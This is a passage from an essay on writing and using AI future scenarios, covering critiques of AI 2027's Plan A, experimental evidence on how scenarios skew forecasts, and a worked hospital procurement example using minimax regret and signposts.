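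The scenario puts a secret Chinese project's chance of victory at less than 10 per cent and concludes that China would have no good reason to attempt one. A reader told the AI Futures Project that China could benefit from the deal without winning, because the deal would slow America down. The reader has a point, since a secret project that costs little might be worth attempting even with a small chance of success. The writers should therefore compare the project's cost with its benefits, including having a backup if the deal collapses.

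Another dispute is about publishing research. Some participants in the discussion with the AI Futures Project feared that someone would discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on hardware too modest for inspectors to find. The team replied that companies would invest less in new methods if they had to share them with competitors. But another participant reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had conceded on a podcast that transparency alone might not slow new methods enough, so most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

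One critic tested that regulation by writing their own scenario. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI seem a little smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. Nothing terrible has happened, so nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The critic concluded that such regulation would at most halve the pace of progress, and suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips instead.

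The story is a good example of scenario scrutiny because it has no villains and everybody in it has an understandable reason to let the problem pass. The team agreed that destroying the chip factories might be at least as good as Plan A. But it worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had advanced AI.

*Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) objects to the economics and argues that readers can reasonably dismiss a whole scenario if one of its key premises is absurd. Whether they can depends on which parts of the scenario rely on that premise. In Plan A, the citizens' dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If growth were much slower, people who lost their jobs would get far less and might vote to end the deal, but inspectors could still count chips. Slower growth would undermine the whole plan only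 if it meant that AI was much less powerful than the team expects, in which case there would be less need for a deal.

In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) argues that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. He wants others to write competing scenarios, both predictive and prescriptive. These would be most useful if they started from the same conditions. Otherwise, a plan could look better just because its author had assumed a more cooperative China.

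### Two hopeful futures without a stated preference

In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, released *AI Pathways*. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two scenarios, using expert interviews and several rounds of comments. In Tool AI, people get many of the benefits expected from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act alone. In d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, communities develop technology from the bottom up and focus on making society more resilient.

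The institute introduced its two scenarios as an alternative to "prescribing a single preferred outcome". It chose these futures because people often mention them but rarely describe them in practical detail. It also invited criticism and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments on forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario.

The institute recommends a general direction, but not one future over the other. It asks what it would take to reach these futures, which is the question behind backcasting, and hopes readers will think about which ones are worth pursuing. A reader who thinks both are naive, or who wants AGI as soon as possible, has no third scenario to choose. One commenter quoted the project as reporting that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The team replied that people seemed to see it as an interim solution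 that kept open the option of building AGI later, which is a reason for choosing it and so comes close to a recommendation.

Both scenarios were chosen partly for being attractive, so a ministry shouldn't use the two on their own as a stress test. They aren't neutral even though they include losses. In d/acc, for instance, rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poorer ones remain exposed to blackouts. There is still a good case for writing only hopeful scenarios, since so many others end in catastrophe that two more grim ones would add little. But readers would have known how to use these two if the institute had written "we think the world should move in one of these directions".

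### Checks for a prescriptive scenario

A prescriptive scenario needs a noticeable label, and people are most likely to remember the title. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* have similar titles, but 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI at publication, while 2040 is the year until which the team would like the world to delay superintelligence. Anyone who hears only the titles could think the team has moved its forecast back by 13 years. The subtitle "Plan A" helps, but people tend to drop subtitles. Within the text, writers can mark which decisions they recommend and which consequences they predict.

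They should also list their favourable assumptions in one place, starting with those that would ruin the plan if they were wrong. The hospital network assumes that its supplier will allow the exemption, that only two trainees will drop out, and that no other hospital will hire the rest. Next to each assumption, the board can write what would show it was wrong and when the network would find out. It will know about the supplier within weeks, but it may not know until 2030 whether its staff will stay.

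Opponents in the scenario should act on their incentives, and it helps to have them played by people who want to win. The AI Futures Project does this with tabletop exercises in which each player pursues the goals of an assigned role. Somebody playing the hospital network's supplier might agree to the exemption and then offer a 10 per cent discount if the network sends every scan through the AI system. The network's finance director would be tempted to accept, so the plan has an opponent inside the organisation too.

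Finally, the writers should include a version in which the plan fails, and work out whether failure would leave people worse off than not trying. Suppose a government expects a loss of 10 without a treaty and 4 with one that succeeds. If a treaty that collapsed would lead to a loss of 12, because the race restarted with far more computing power, the treaty would need at least a 25 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile (0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 12 = 10). If destroying the new data centres reduced the loss after a collapse to 10.5, a chance of about 8 per cent would be enough. This is why reversibility matters so much in Plan A, and why the team needs to show that both governments would destroy their data centres during a crisis.

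In the hospital network's failing version, the finance director accepts the discount and the backup team gets almost no practice in 2030. When the outage comes, the team reads 2,500 scans in a month instead of 5,000, and 3,500 scans are late instead of 1,000. Without a team, 6,000 would have been late, so the board can still go ahead if it thinks even this smaller benefit is worth the cost of the training.

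## Writing the narratives: what experiments show about their effect on readers

The hospital network's four scenarios now differ greatly in detail. Automated Wards has two rival suppliers, a month-long outage, scan results in the middle of the night and courts that blame the suppliers for mistakes. Shared Wards is still a table row listing three outcomes. If the network sent the scenarios to its managers like this, many would probably think Automated Wards was the most likely because they could picture it. Experiments partly support this worry, but researchers disagree about whether scenarios make people more or less sure of their forecasts.

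### Why a future seems likelier once people have pictured it

In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In a passage that Derbyshire and colleagues quote, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people treat the plausibility of the scenarios they can think of, or the difficulty of thinking of any, as a clue to how likely the event is.

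A written scenario saves readers the work of imagining how an event could happen. A manager who has never considered how AI could end up reading scans without a clinician may find it hard to imagine, and so call it unlikely. Once she has read about a shortage of radiologists, a supplier's trial and a regulator's decision, she can retrace the steps in seconds. Her estimate of the likelihood should rise if she has learned about a real route she didn't know, but the steps come to mind just as easily if the writer made them up.

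The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book on expert judgement. According to Econlib (2006), he had them imagine many ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158 per cent. People concentrating on one path find it hard to keep the others in mind, so they give each outcome in turn a generous estimate.

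Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise foxes who specialised in the topic made the worst errors. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and it grew with the amount of detail. When experts learned that their numbers contradicted each other, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they had formed during the exercise.

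Rescaling the numbers doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that the hospital network's managers read the scenarios and then estimate how many radiographers hospitals will employ in 2031:

| Outcome | Estimate | Divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half of today's number | 45% | 28% |
| Between half and today's number | 60% | 38% |
| More than today's number | 53% | 34% |
| Total | 158% | 100% |

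The right-hand column adds up, but the figures for the two more dramatic outcomes are probably still too high if imagining change inflates estimates more than imagining continuity does. The network would do better to ask for estimates before anyone reads a scenario, then ask managers to explain any they change after reading.

Tetlock's experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so the exercise made them less accurate. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the fact that their probabilities added up to 158 per cent, because it comes from only two topics. On a topic where something dramatic did happen, the same inflation could have made their forecasts more accurate, and AI may be such a topic. But a total of 158 per cent is an error whatever happens, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

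Officials seem to have a similar weakness even without scenarios. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. ScienceBlog's report on the study describes their tendency to confirm rather than refute the possibilities they are shown. Even when participants were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some first spent two minutes looking at how earlier groups had performed, which made a measurable difference. A scenario report could open with a similar warning about inflated probabilities, though the study did not test whether this helps people who then read a story.

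### Confidence and the width of a range

Many planners use scenarios to make people less sure of a single forecast. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found some evidence that scenarios have this effect on MBA students. The students forecast figures such as profit margins or market share for strategic issues they had chosen, giving ranges they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, but there was no comparison group, so some may have done so just because they had spent longer on the question.

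In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 undergraduates no scenario, one scenario or two, and asked them to forecast things like world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than students who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain students were about the values they forecast.

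The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because confidence in a forecast is different from the width of its range. A hospital manager might expect between 100 and 200 radiographers to lose their jobs, read the scenarios, widen her range to between 50 and 300, and feel surer of her answer. This is reasonable, because a wider range is more likely to contain the right number. Scenario writers who want to know whether a draft has made readers consider more outcomes should therefore ask them for a range rather than how confident they are, since greater confidence could be mistaken for a narrower view.

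Adding more causes to a scenario may make it look thorough without making readers consider more extreme outcomes. In the experiment on house prices and COVID-19 deaths by Derbyshire and colleagues, participants who saw diagrams with more causes and more links between them rated these as clearly more complex than the simple diagrams, but didn't give significantly wider ranges of outcomes.

### One scenario, then the whole set

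Students making a forecast in a classroom have less at stake than a board making a real decision. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people closer to the usual users of scenarios, including transport executives, owners of haulage firms and government planners. American transport agencies had invited them to one-day workshops to advise on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years.

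A few days before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against each investment and said how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. Each group watched a video about its scenario, discussed it and judged the investments. Its members then answered the original questions again. After lunch, all the experts saw every scenario, heard how the other groups had judged the investments, and answered the questions a third time.

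Confidence can stay the same while opinions change a good deal. At a state transport department, more than half of the 343 recommendations that the researchers could compare had changed in some way by the end of the day, and the number supporting the investments fell from 274 to 249. But the number that experts called "highly certain" only went from 158 to 157. At a port, average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

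Experts who considered a single scenario tended to shift their opinions towards what it favoured. At the port, they changed 62 judgements of investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these changes were favourable. They also changed 70 judgements of investments that their group had found wasteful, and 48 of these changes were unfavourable. Part of this shift may have come from experts trying to be consistent with their group's vote, which they had just taken part in and which the researchers used to classify the investments. Even so, a manager who reads only Automated Wards may well turn against training radiographers before she has seen a scenario in which the network needs them.

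Seeing the whole set seems to have made experts more interested in keeping their options open. At a federal agency, 27 experts each chose one of four investment strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure:

| Strategy | Before | After all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set aside funds for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

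Half of the choices were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed money immediately. The workshops had no comparison group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. A day of discussing freight with knowledgeable people might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The 351 choices came from only 27 people, so a few experts who changed their minds about everything could account for much of the difference.

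Reading scenarios as a set can also lead people to exaggerate the differences between them. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts for a scenario when they also saw one with the opposite outlook. Those given a pessimistic scenario were gloomier about it, and more confident, when an optimistic one appeared beside it. This suggests that pairing a best case with a worst case is a poor way to encourage caution. The same effect might occur in readers of *AI 2027*, which has Race and Slowdown endings, although those are much longer than the texts usually used in forecasting experiments. Writers can reduce the problem by asking readers to write down what they expect in one scenario before they open the next.

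Other experiments are more favourable to scenarios. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, gave 252 graduate management students a decision to make. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when only the wording changes, such as when "90 per cent of scans are on time" becomes "10 per cent of scans are late". It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated this quality themselves, and people who have worked through several scenarios may rate their decision highly because of the effort they put in.

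*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game in which players had to change their strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures were better at giving up a strategy that had stopped working, because they came to believe in a new one, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Believing in an imagined future can therefore help a manager who is reluctant to abandon a failing plan, even if it hinders a forecaster. An organisation should decide whether its scenarios are meant to help people change strategy or to help them forecast before it chooses how vivid to make them.

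Abdelwahed and colleagues (2026) call the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision "mixed". That seems fair, since the studies measured different things and several compared the same people before and after a long exercise. The evidence that scenarios should be written carefully is stronger than the evidence that they make people wiser.

### Readers and writers of AI scenarios

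These studies were about freight, Canadian politics, house prices and business strategy, so applying them to AI is partly guesswork. Many people already have strong opinions about AI, some of them from films, and scenarios seem less likely to change strong opinions. After reading one scenario, experts in the transport workshops changed only about 36 per cent of the judgements they had been surest of, compared with 56 per cent of all judgements at the transport department and 71 per cent at the port. Part of the gap comes from the measure, since someone who is already certain cannot become more certain.

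The same AI story could therefore have opposite effects on different readers. The forum post *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* claimed that people reject specific stories of AI disaster, which sounds like how Tetlock's hedgehogs reacted to scenarios. A curious specialist might react more like his foxes and judge every story likely. If half the readers raised their estimates by 20 percentage points and half lowered them by 20, the average wouldn't change, and the writers might wrongly conclude that the story had no effect. They should look at individual changes as well as the average.

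The public workshops on the Government Office for Science's 2023 AI scenarios don't show how the scenarios affected people's opinions, because there was no similar group that discussed AI without seeing them. Telling participants that the scenarios concentrated on risks could also have made them keener on regulation.

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people to write AI scenarios instead of reading them. News consumers, technology developers and content creators in the European Union wrote stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news in five years' time. Each story needed a setting, a plot, and characters with motives. The researchers analysed 119 responses for harms and possible remedies, including ones that experts might have missed.

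The researchers offered a £2 bonus to the writers of the best 10% of stories, judged on how creative, specific, believable and plausible they were. This is a sensible way to get usable stories, but specific and believable details also make an event seem more likely. Users should therefore treat such a collection as a list of possibilities, not as evidence of what will probably happen. The instructions asked only for negative impacts, so the stories can't show whether the writers expected more harm than good.

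Scenarios drafted with a language model also call for care because, as Abdelwahed and colleagues note, they read smoothly but often contradict themselves. A reader who finds the story easy to follow may miss a contradiction, such as a supplier that goes bankrupt on one page and wins a contract on the next.

### Writing up the hospital scenarios

The evidence for common advice on writing scenarios varies a lot:

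| Choice | Basis | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Give every scenario similar length and detail | Experiments: Tetlock found that detail inflated probabilities | How far equal detail evens out readers' estimates |
| Show readers the whole set | Experiments: one scenario pulled experts its own way | How much of the later change came from discussion |
| Use neutral names | Practice: GO-Science chose more neutral names in 2026 | Whether a name changes a decision |
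| State the assumptions first | Practice | Whether readers remember them after a vivid story |
| Separate firm from speculative details | Practice, with a reason from the experiments on detail | Whether a label weakens the effect of a detail |
| Follow a character | Practice: ARL/CNI use one in every scenario | Whether readers adopt the character's opinions |

The network should start by developing Shared Wards, in which AI acts alone, many suppliers compete and most staff keep their jobs. Automated Wards has a month-long outage, so Shared Wards also needs a bad event, one that follows from its own conditions. Otherwise the two would be unbalanced even at equal length, because one would have a disaster and the other only statistics. For example, two suppliers' systems might read the same scan differently, and a patient might wait three weeks while the hospital found out which was right. Shared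 Wards also needs a reason for hospitals to keep their staff, such as demand for scans growing as fast as AI speeds up the work.

Trimming Automated Wards would also even out the set, and is often a better way to do it. A detail that doesn't affect the training plan or the contract makes the scenario easier to picture but doesn't help anyone decide. The courts' decision about liability should stay because it affects the contract, but the judge's name should be cut.

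The network's scenario names also need attention, because "Open Tools" and "Shared Wards" sound friendly while "Big-Vendor Tools" sounds like a complaint. The network could test the four names by showing them to people who haven't read the scenarios and asking which world they would prefer. If nearly everybody gives the same answer, the names are biased. The board already knows these names, so changing them now might cause confusion. The network could instead print the three outcomes under each title, such as "AI assists, few suppliers, low displacement" under Big-Vendor Tools.

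Assumptions are easy to lose in a story because writers use the same past tense for things they are sure of and things they have invented. Part of Automated Wards could have a key like this:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| People who start training now will be working in 2031 | Firm: the length of the courses is known |
| Hospitals let AI issue results alone | Assumption that defines the scenario |
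| Courts hold suppliers responsible | Consequence that the writers think likely if no clinician signs |
| Exactly two suppliers dominate | Illustration of "few suppliers" |
| Patients get results within an hour | Illustration: it could be ten minutes or a day |

A manager who thinks two hours is more realistic than one can then correct that detail without rejecting the scenario. She can also see that disputing the second row means asking for a different scenario. The key should come before the story, because foxes in Tetlock's study stayed close to their inflated estimates even after learning about the contradiction. That result concerned probabilities rather than labels, so putting the key first is only a reasonable guess.

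### Invented characters

Characters are popular because they make a distant world easier to understand. Kieslich and colleagues cite the view that a good scenario has compelling characters as well as a plausible story. If that is right, a character probably also makes the world easier to picture, and so makes it seem more probable. Writers who put a character in their favourite scenario and leave the others as lists of facts would give it an advantage, even if unintentionally.

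ARL/CNI avoid this by following Dr. Alex Rutherford, their fictional research funder, through all four worlds. Because her job stays the same, readers can compare how each world affects her. But as a foundation director, she is fairly secure in all of them. In Autonomous AI, where there are fewer jobs for junior researchers and library staff, a story about a 25-year-old library assistant would leave a very different impression of the same conditions.

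Rutherford also draws conclusions, for example about what would make universities more innovative, and readers who like her may adopt them without checking. A safer character would run into a problem and leave the reader to solve it. In Automated Wards, a radiographer, Priya, could arrive for a night shift, find that the supplier's system has failed, and count 140 scans that nobody on duty can read. The story should end there, because having her thank the board for training a backup team would give readers a solution.

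The hospital network could give two characters with different interests, such as Priya and a patient in a small town, about 150 words each in every scenario. Readers who sympathise with one would then also read about the other. In Automated Wards, the patient gets his result in an hour while Priya worries about her job. In Open Tools, he waits four days and she has plenty of work.

The network can test whether Priya affects the managers' estimates. It could randomly assign 20 managers to read the scenarios with the characters and another 20 to read the same scenarios without them, then ask both groups how likely it is that many radiographers will lose their jobs by 2031. If individual answers typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, a difference of less than about 12 points between the groups could easily be chance, so a test this small would detect only a large effect.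 If the managers who read about Priya gave an average of 50 per cent and the others 30 per cent, the network should rewrite her part or take her out.

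## Testing decisions against the set and revising it as events arrive

The hospital network's board is considering three options for buying AI: signing a long contract with one supplier, buying a system that can run several suppliers' software, or postponing the decision by renewing its current short agreements for two more years. The planning team will stress-test each option in all four of its scenarios.

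### From a list of options to a choice

The team should list its options, including waiting, before it scores any of them. Boards often choose to wait without noticing that this is a decision. The team then judges every option in every scenario, looks for one that does tolerably well in all of them, and names the signposts that would change its choice. The Government Office for Science suggests judging options by asking which features of a scenario would help or hinder a policy, who would gain or lose, and what the team would have to start, stop or adapt today.

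These invented scores, out of 10, combine the cost of the software with the number of scans that the network reads late:

| Option | Big-Vendor Tools | Open Tools | Shared Wards | Automated Wards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-supplier contract | 10 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Multi-supplier system | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Waiting | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The single-supplier contract does best in Big-Vendor Tools because it fixes the price before the few suppliers raise prices. It did badly in Open Tools, where prices halve, but suppose the supplier has since agreed to lower its price if the market falls. The multi-supplier system costs more to run. Some of its small suppliers go bankrupt in Open Tools, and in Shared Wards two of its systems sometimes give different readings of the same scan.

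In Automated Wards, a month-long outage leaves the network unable to read its scans if it has only one supplier, but with several it can send some scans to another system. Waiting to sign a contract keeps the network from depending on any supplier, but patients wait longer for results, and the network may pay more when it signs.

The team can compare the options by regret, which is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same scenario. In the Open Tools scenario, for example, waiting scores 5 and the best option scores 7, so waiting has a regret of 2.

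| Option | Big-Vendor Tools | Open Tools | Shared Wards | Automated Wards | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-supplier contract | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Multi-supplier system | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If the board wants to minimize its largest regret, a rule called minimax regret, it should choose the multi-supplier system. But if the writers had left out Automated Wards because it seemed too extreme, the largest regrets would have been 0, 2 and 5, and the rule would have favored the single-supplier contract. The people who choose the scenarios can therefore determine what the network buys.

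Leaving out mild scenarios can have a similar effect. The Department of Health and Social Care kept three of the GO-Science scenarios, and a hospital plan that works only if AI keeps improving could pass in all three.

### How much the choice depends on the scores

The single-supplier contract would win if it scored more than 3 in Automated Wards, because its largest regret would then be less than 2. So the board can skip most arguments about the table and focus on how bad a month without that supplier would be.

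The network could also try to improve the single-supplier option by keeping a team that can read scans without AI. If this lowered the score by one point in each of the first three scenarios and raised it to 4 in Automated Wards, the scores would be 9, 6, 7 and 4. The regret would be 1 in every scenario, which beats the multi-supplier system. But the team needs real scans to practise on, and the supplier hasn't agreed to that. Until it does, the multi-supplier system is the better choice under this rule.

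Minimax regret needs no probabilities, which helps when nobody can agree on them but can also make the board too cautious. If the first three scenarios are equally likely, the single-supplier contract averages 8.3 across them and the multi-supplier system averages 7. The multi-supplier system then has the higher expected score across all four scenarios only if the chance of Automated Wards is above about 21 per cent.

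The network earlier estimated a 5 to 20 per cent chance that AI acts alone and many radiographers lose their jobs, and Automated Wards also requires few suppliers. On those figures, the single-supplier contract has the higher expected score. With a 10 per cent chance of Automated Wards, the contract would average 7.5 and the multi-supplier system 6.8. Choosing the multi-supplier system would then mean giving up an average of 0.7 points to protect against a month without scan results. A hospital should know it is giving up that much, but it could reasonably do so, particularly since its probabilities rest on weak evidence.

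GO-Science also recommends testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy fails, a trend stops, or something unexpected happens. One of its examples is a world where the big technology companies no longer keep up with the most advanced AI. The hospital network could test a related shock in which both its suppliers rent their AI from the same technology company. A failure at that company would stop both systems at once, and the multi-supplier system's 5 in Automated Wards could fall to almost nothing.

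### Twenty policies for Europe

CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes a larger stress test. CFG began with more than forty policies for Europe, drawn largely from its earlier research, and looked for those that would do well in all five of its scenarios. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, political tractability, difficulty and robustness across the scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending it, and each chose a top ten.

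CFG kept twenty policies that performed strongly across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. If three or more evaluators saw significant risks from a policy in particular scenarios, CFG flagged it as potentially controversial. It rated six of the twenty as very urgent:

- a unified European capital market
- AI experts in government, at close to industry pay
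- special zones where companies can get permits for computing infrastructure more easily
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure
- research on making AI models harder to misuse
- basic research on AI safety

The other fourteen of the twenty policies include protecting tax revenue against job losses and building a secure European data centre. Half of the twenty concern only AI, and the rest also involve areas such as energy, defence and finance. Seven need legislation, nine need money and four need both.

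CFG judged the robustness of the capital market policy by rating its importance in each scenario. It called the policy critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. These ratings suggest that the policy would help in all five scenarios, but readers can't calculate regret from them because they don't compare the policy with the best alternative in each scenario. In Plateau, for example, governments might gain more by putting the same political effort into helping firms adopt AI.

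CFG also rated the capital market low for political tractability and high for difficulty, yet put it at the top of its list. That ranking makes sense if the benefits are large enough, but a policy that would do well in every scenario once adopted can still fail because governments never adopt it.

A bigger problem with judging the policies one at a time is that CFG warns governments not to pick and choose, because the policies depend on each other. For instance, its proposed jointly run European research centre for AI would need computing power from the special zones. If the policies are so closely linked, the evaluators should also test incomplete packages. Even if each of the twenty policies had an independent 80 per cent chance of adoption, the chance that all would be adopted is about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰).

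Looking for robust policies also disfavours those that matter enormously in one scenario and hardly at all in the others. CFG acknowledges that it gave such policies lower priority. A government could still prepare some of them, such as emergency powers over data centres, and decide in advance what would trigger their use.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science made a shorter and less formal list of "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and collaborating internationally. It separately listed choices that involve trade-offs, such as how freely people should be able to use and modify a powerful model. A government can start on the low-regret areas immediately, and may gain more from watching signposts before it makes the other choices.

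### Choosing signposts

A useful signpost must look different in different scenarios and appear while there is still time to act. News that AI writes nearly all computer code would be a poor signpost for the 2026 GO-Science set, because this happens in both slow-progress scenarios and both continued-progress scenarios.

GO-Science asks its users what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards. Its scenarios and evidence contain several candidates:

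| | Software tasks AI can complete | Delay before open-weight models catch up | Use by firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 12 hours, with about 50% success | About 3 months | About 1 in 4 use AI |
| Slow Burn | Days | Shorter | A small proportion have integrated it |
| Open Frontier | Days | Much shorter | A sizeable minority have integrated it |
| Augmented Growth | A month or longer | Somewhat shorter | About half have adopted it |
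| Transformation Economy | A month or longer | About 18 months | The majority use it |
| Take-Off | Any length | Longer | Most use it |

The length of tasks would help distinguish slow progress from fast, but not Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy. The delay for open-weight models would distinguish those two scenarios. It also matters to the hospital network because small suppliers can build on open-weight models. If the delay grew from three months towards eighteen, small suppliers would find it harder to compete, and the network should expect fewer of them.

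Measures need consistent definitions too. A firm can use AI without having integrated it into its work, so the quarter of firms that use AI in 2026 doesn't show that the world has already passed Slow Burn. GO-Science saw early signs in 2026 that AI might soon complete software tasks that take people weeks, which are longer tasks than AI can do in either of its slow scenarios. That would count strongly against those scenarios only if AI could do such tasks reliably.

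The hospital network can attach an action to each of its own signposts:

| Signpost | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's decision on scan reports without a clinician's signature | Refusal, or no decision by the end of 2028 | Reconsider a single-supplier contract |
| Two largest suppliers' share of hospital contracts | 80 per cent | Agree long-term prices with both |
| Outages at other hospitals | One lasts a week | Train more people to read scans without AI |
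| Companies whose models the suppliers use | Both suppliers use the same one | Look for a supplier that uses another |

A month-long outage would clearly indicate the Automated Wards scenario, but by then the other supplier would have stopped accepting new customers. A week-long outage elsewhere is less conclusive but gives the network time to prepare. The board should agree on the thresholds now, because once it has paid for a multi-supplier system, it may be reluctant to admit that it no longer needs one.

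### How AI forecasts have compared with events

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an earlier AI scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the scenario's publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Alexander worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so his praise isn't independent. People are also more likely to remember a forecast from 2021 if it turned out well.

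*AI 2027* has a more systematic assessment, though its own team carried it out. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
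| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team concluded that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. It reached the 65 per cent figure by averaging across categories so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

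The result for one measure also depends on which prediction is used for comparison. Progress in the length of software tasks that AI could complete was 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of the team's model that matched the dates in *AI 2027*, but only 66 per cent as fast as on the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

Another measure was uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply to the blog Second Thoughts, the team said uplift scored just 17 per cent mainly because it had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than because uplift had grown slowly since. The team also said that revenue had moved further ahead of its predictions since the grading and that the leading company's valuation seemed to have largely caught up. Both changes would raise the overall figure from 65 per cent towards the 75 per cent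 obtained by counting predictions separately.

That difference matters to anyone planning by the dates in *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence, running from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted speed, the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029; at 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

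An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. Only six months had passed since publication, so a month's delay means progress at about 83 per cent of the predicted speed, which is closer to the 65 per cent figure than it sounds. According to the assessment, these early predictions were also the easiest to check. None of these results shows whether AI will speed up its own research as dramatically as the scenario predicts for 2027.

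The team's forecasts have also moved in both directions. The predicted dates became later during 2025, but Kokotajlo brought his median date for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project added uplift and revenue to the evidence in its forecasting model, and it titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A ministry that delayed its plans after reading the 65 per cent figure in February would soon have had reason to speed them up again.

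Another much-discussed forecast, "Situational Awareness", predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2027. *Situational awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the forecast's main predictions to be on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong. It also stated what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later. Scenario writers could do the same with their signposts.

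### What changed in the GO-Science scenarios

Nobody can grade the 2023 GO-Science set in this way, because it didn't predict how fast anything would happen. But the Government Office for Science published a list of changes with its 2026 scenarios, matching each with the most similar earlier one. Four of the five continue an earlier scenario:

| 2023 and 2026 scenarios | Capability | Access | Safety | Adoption | Cooperation |
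|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| AI Wild West → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

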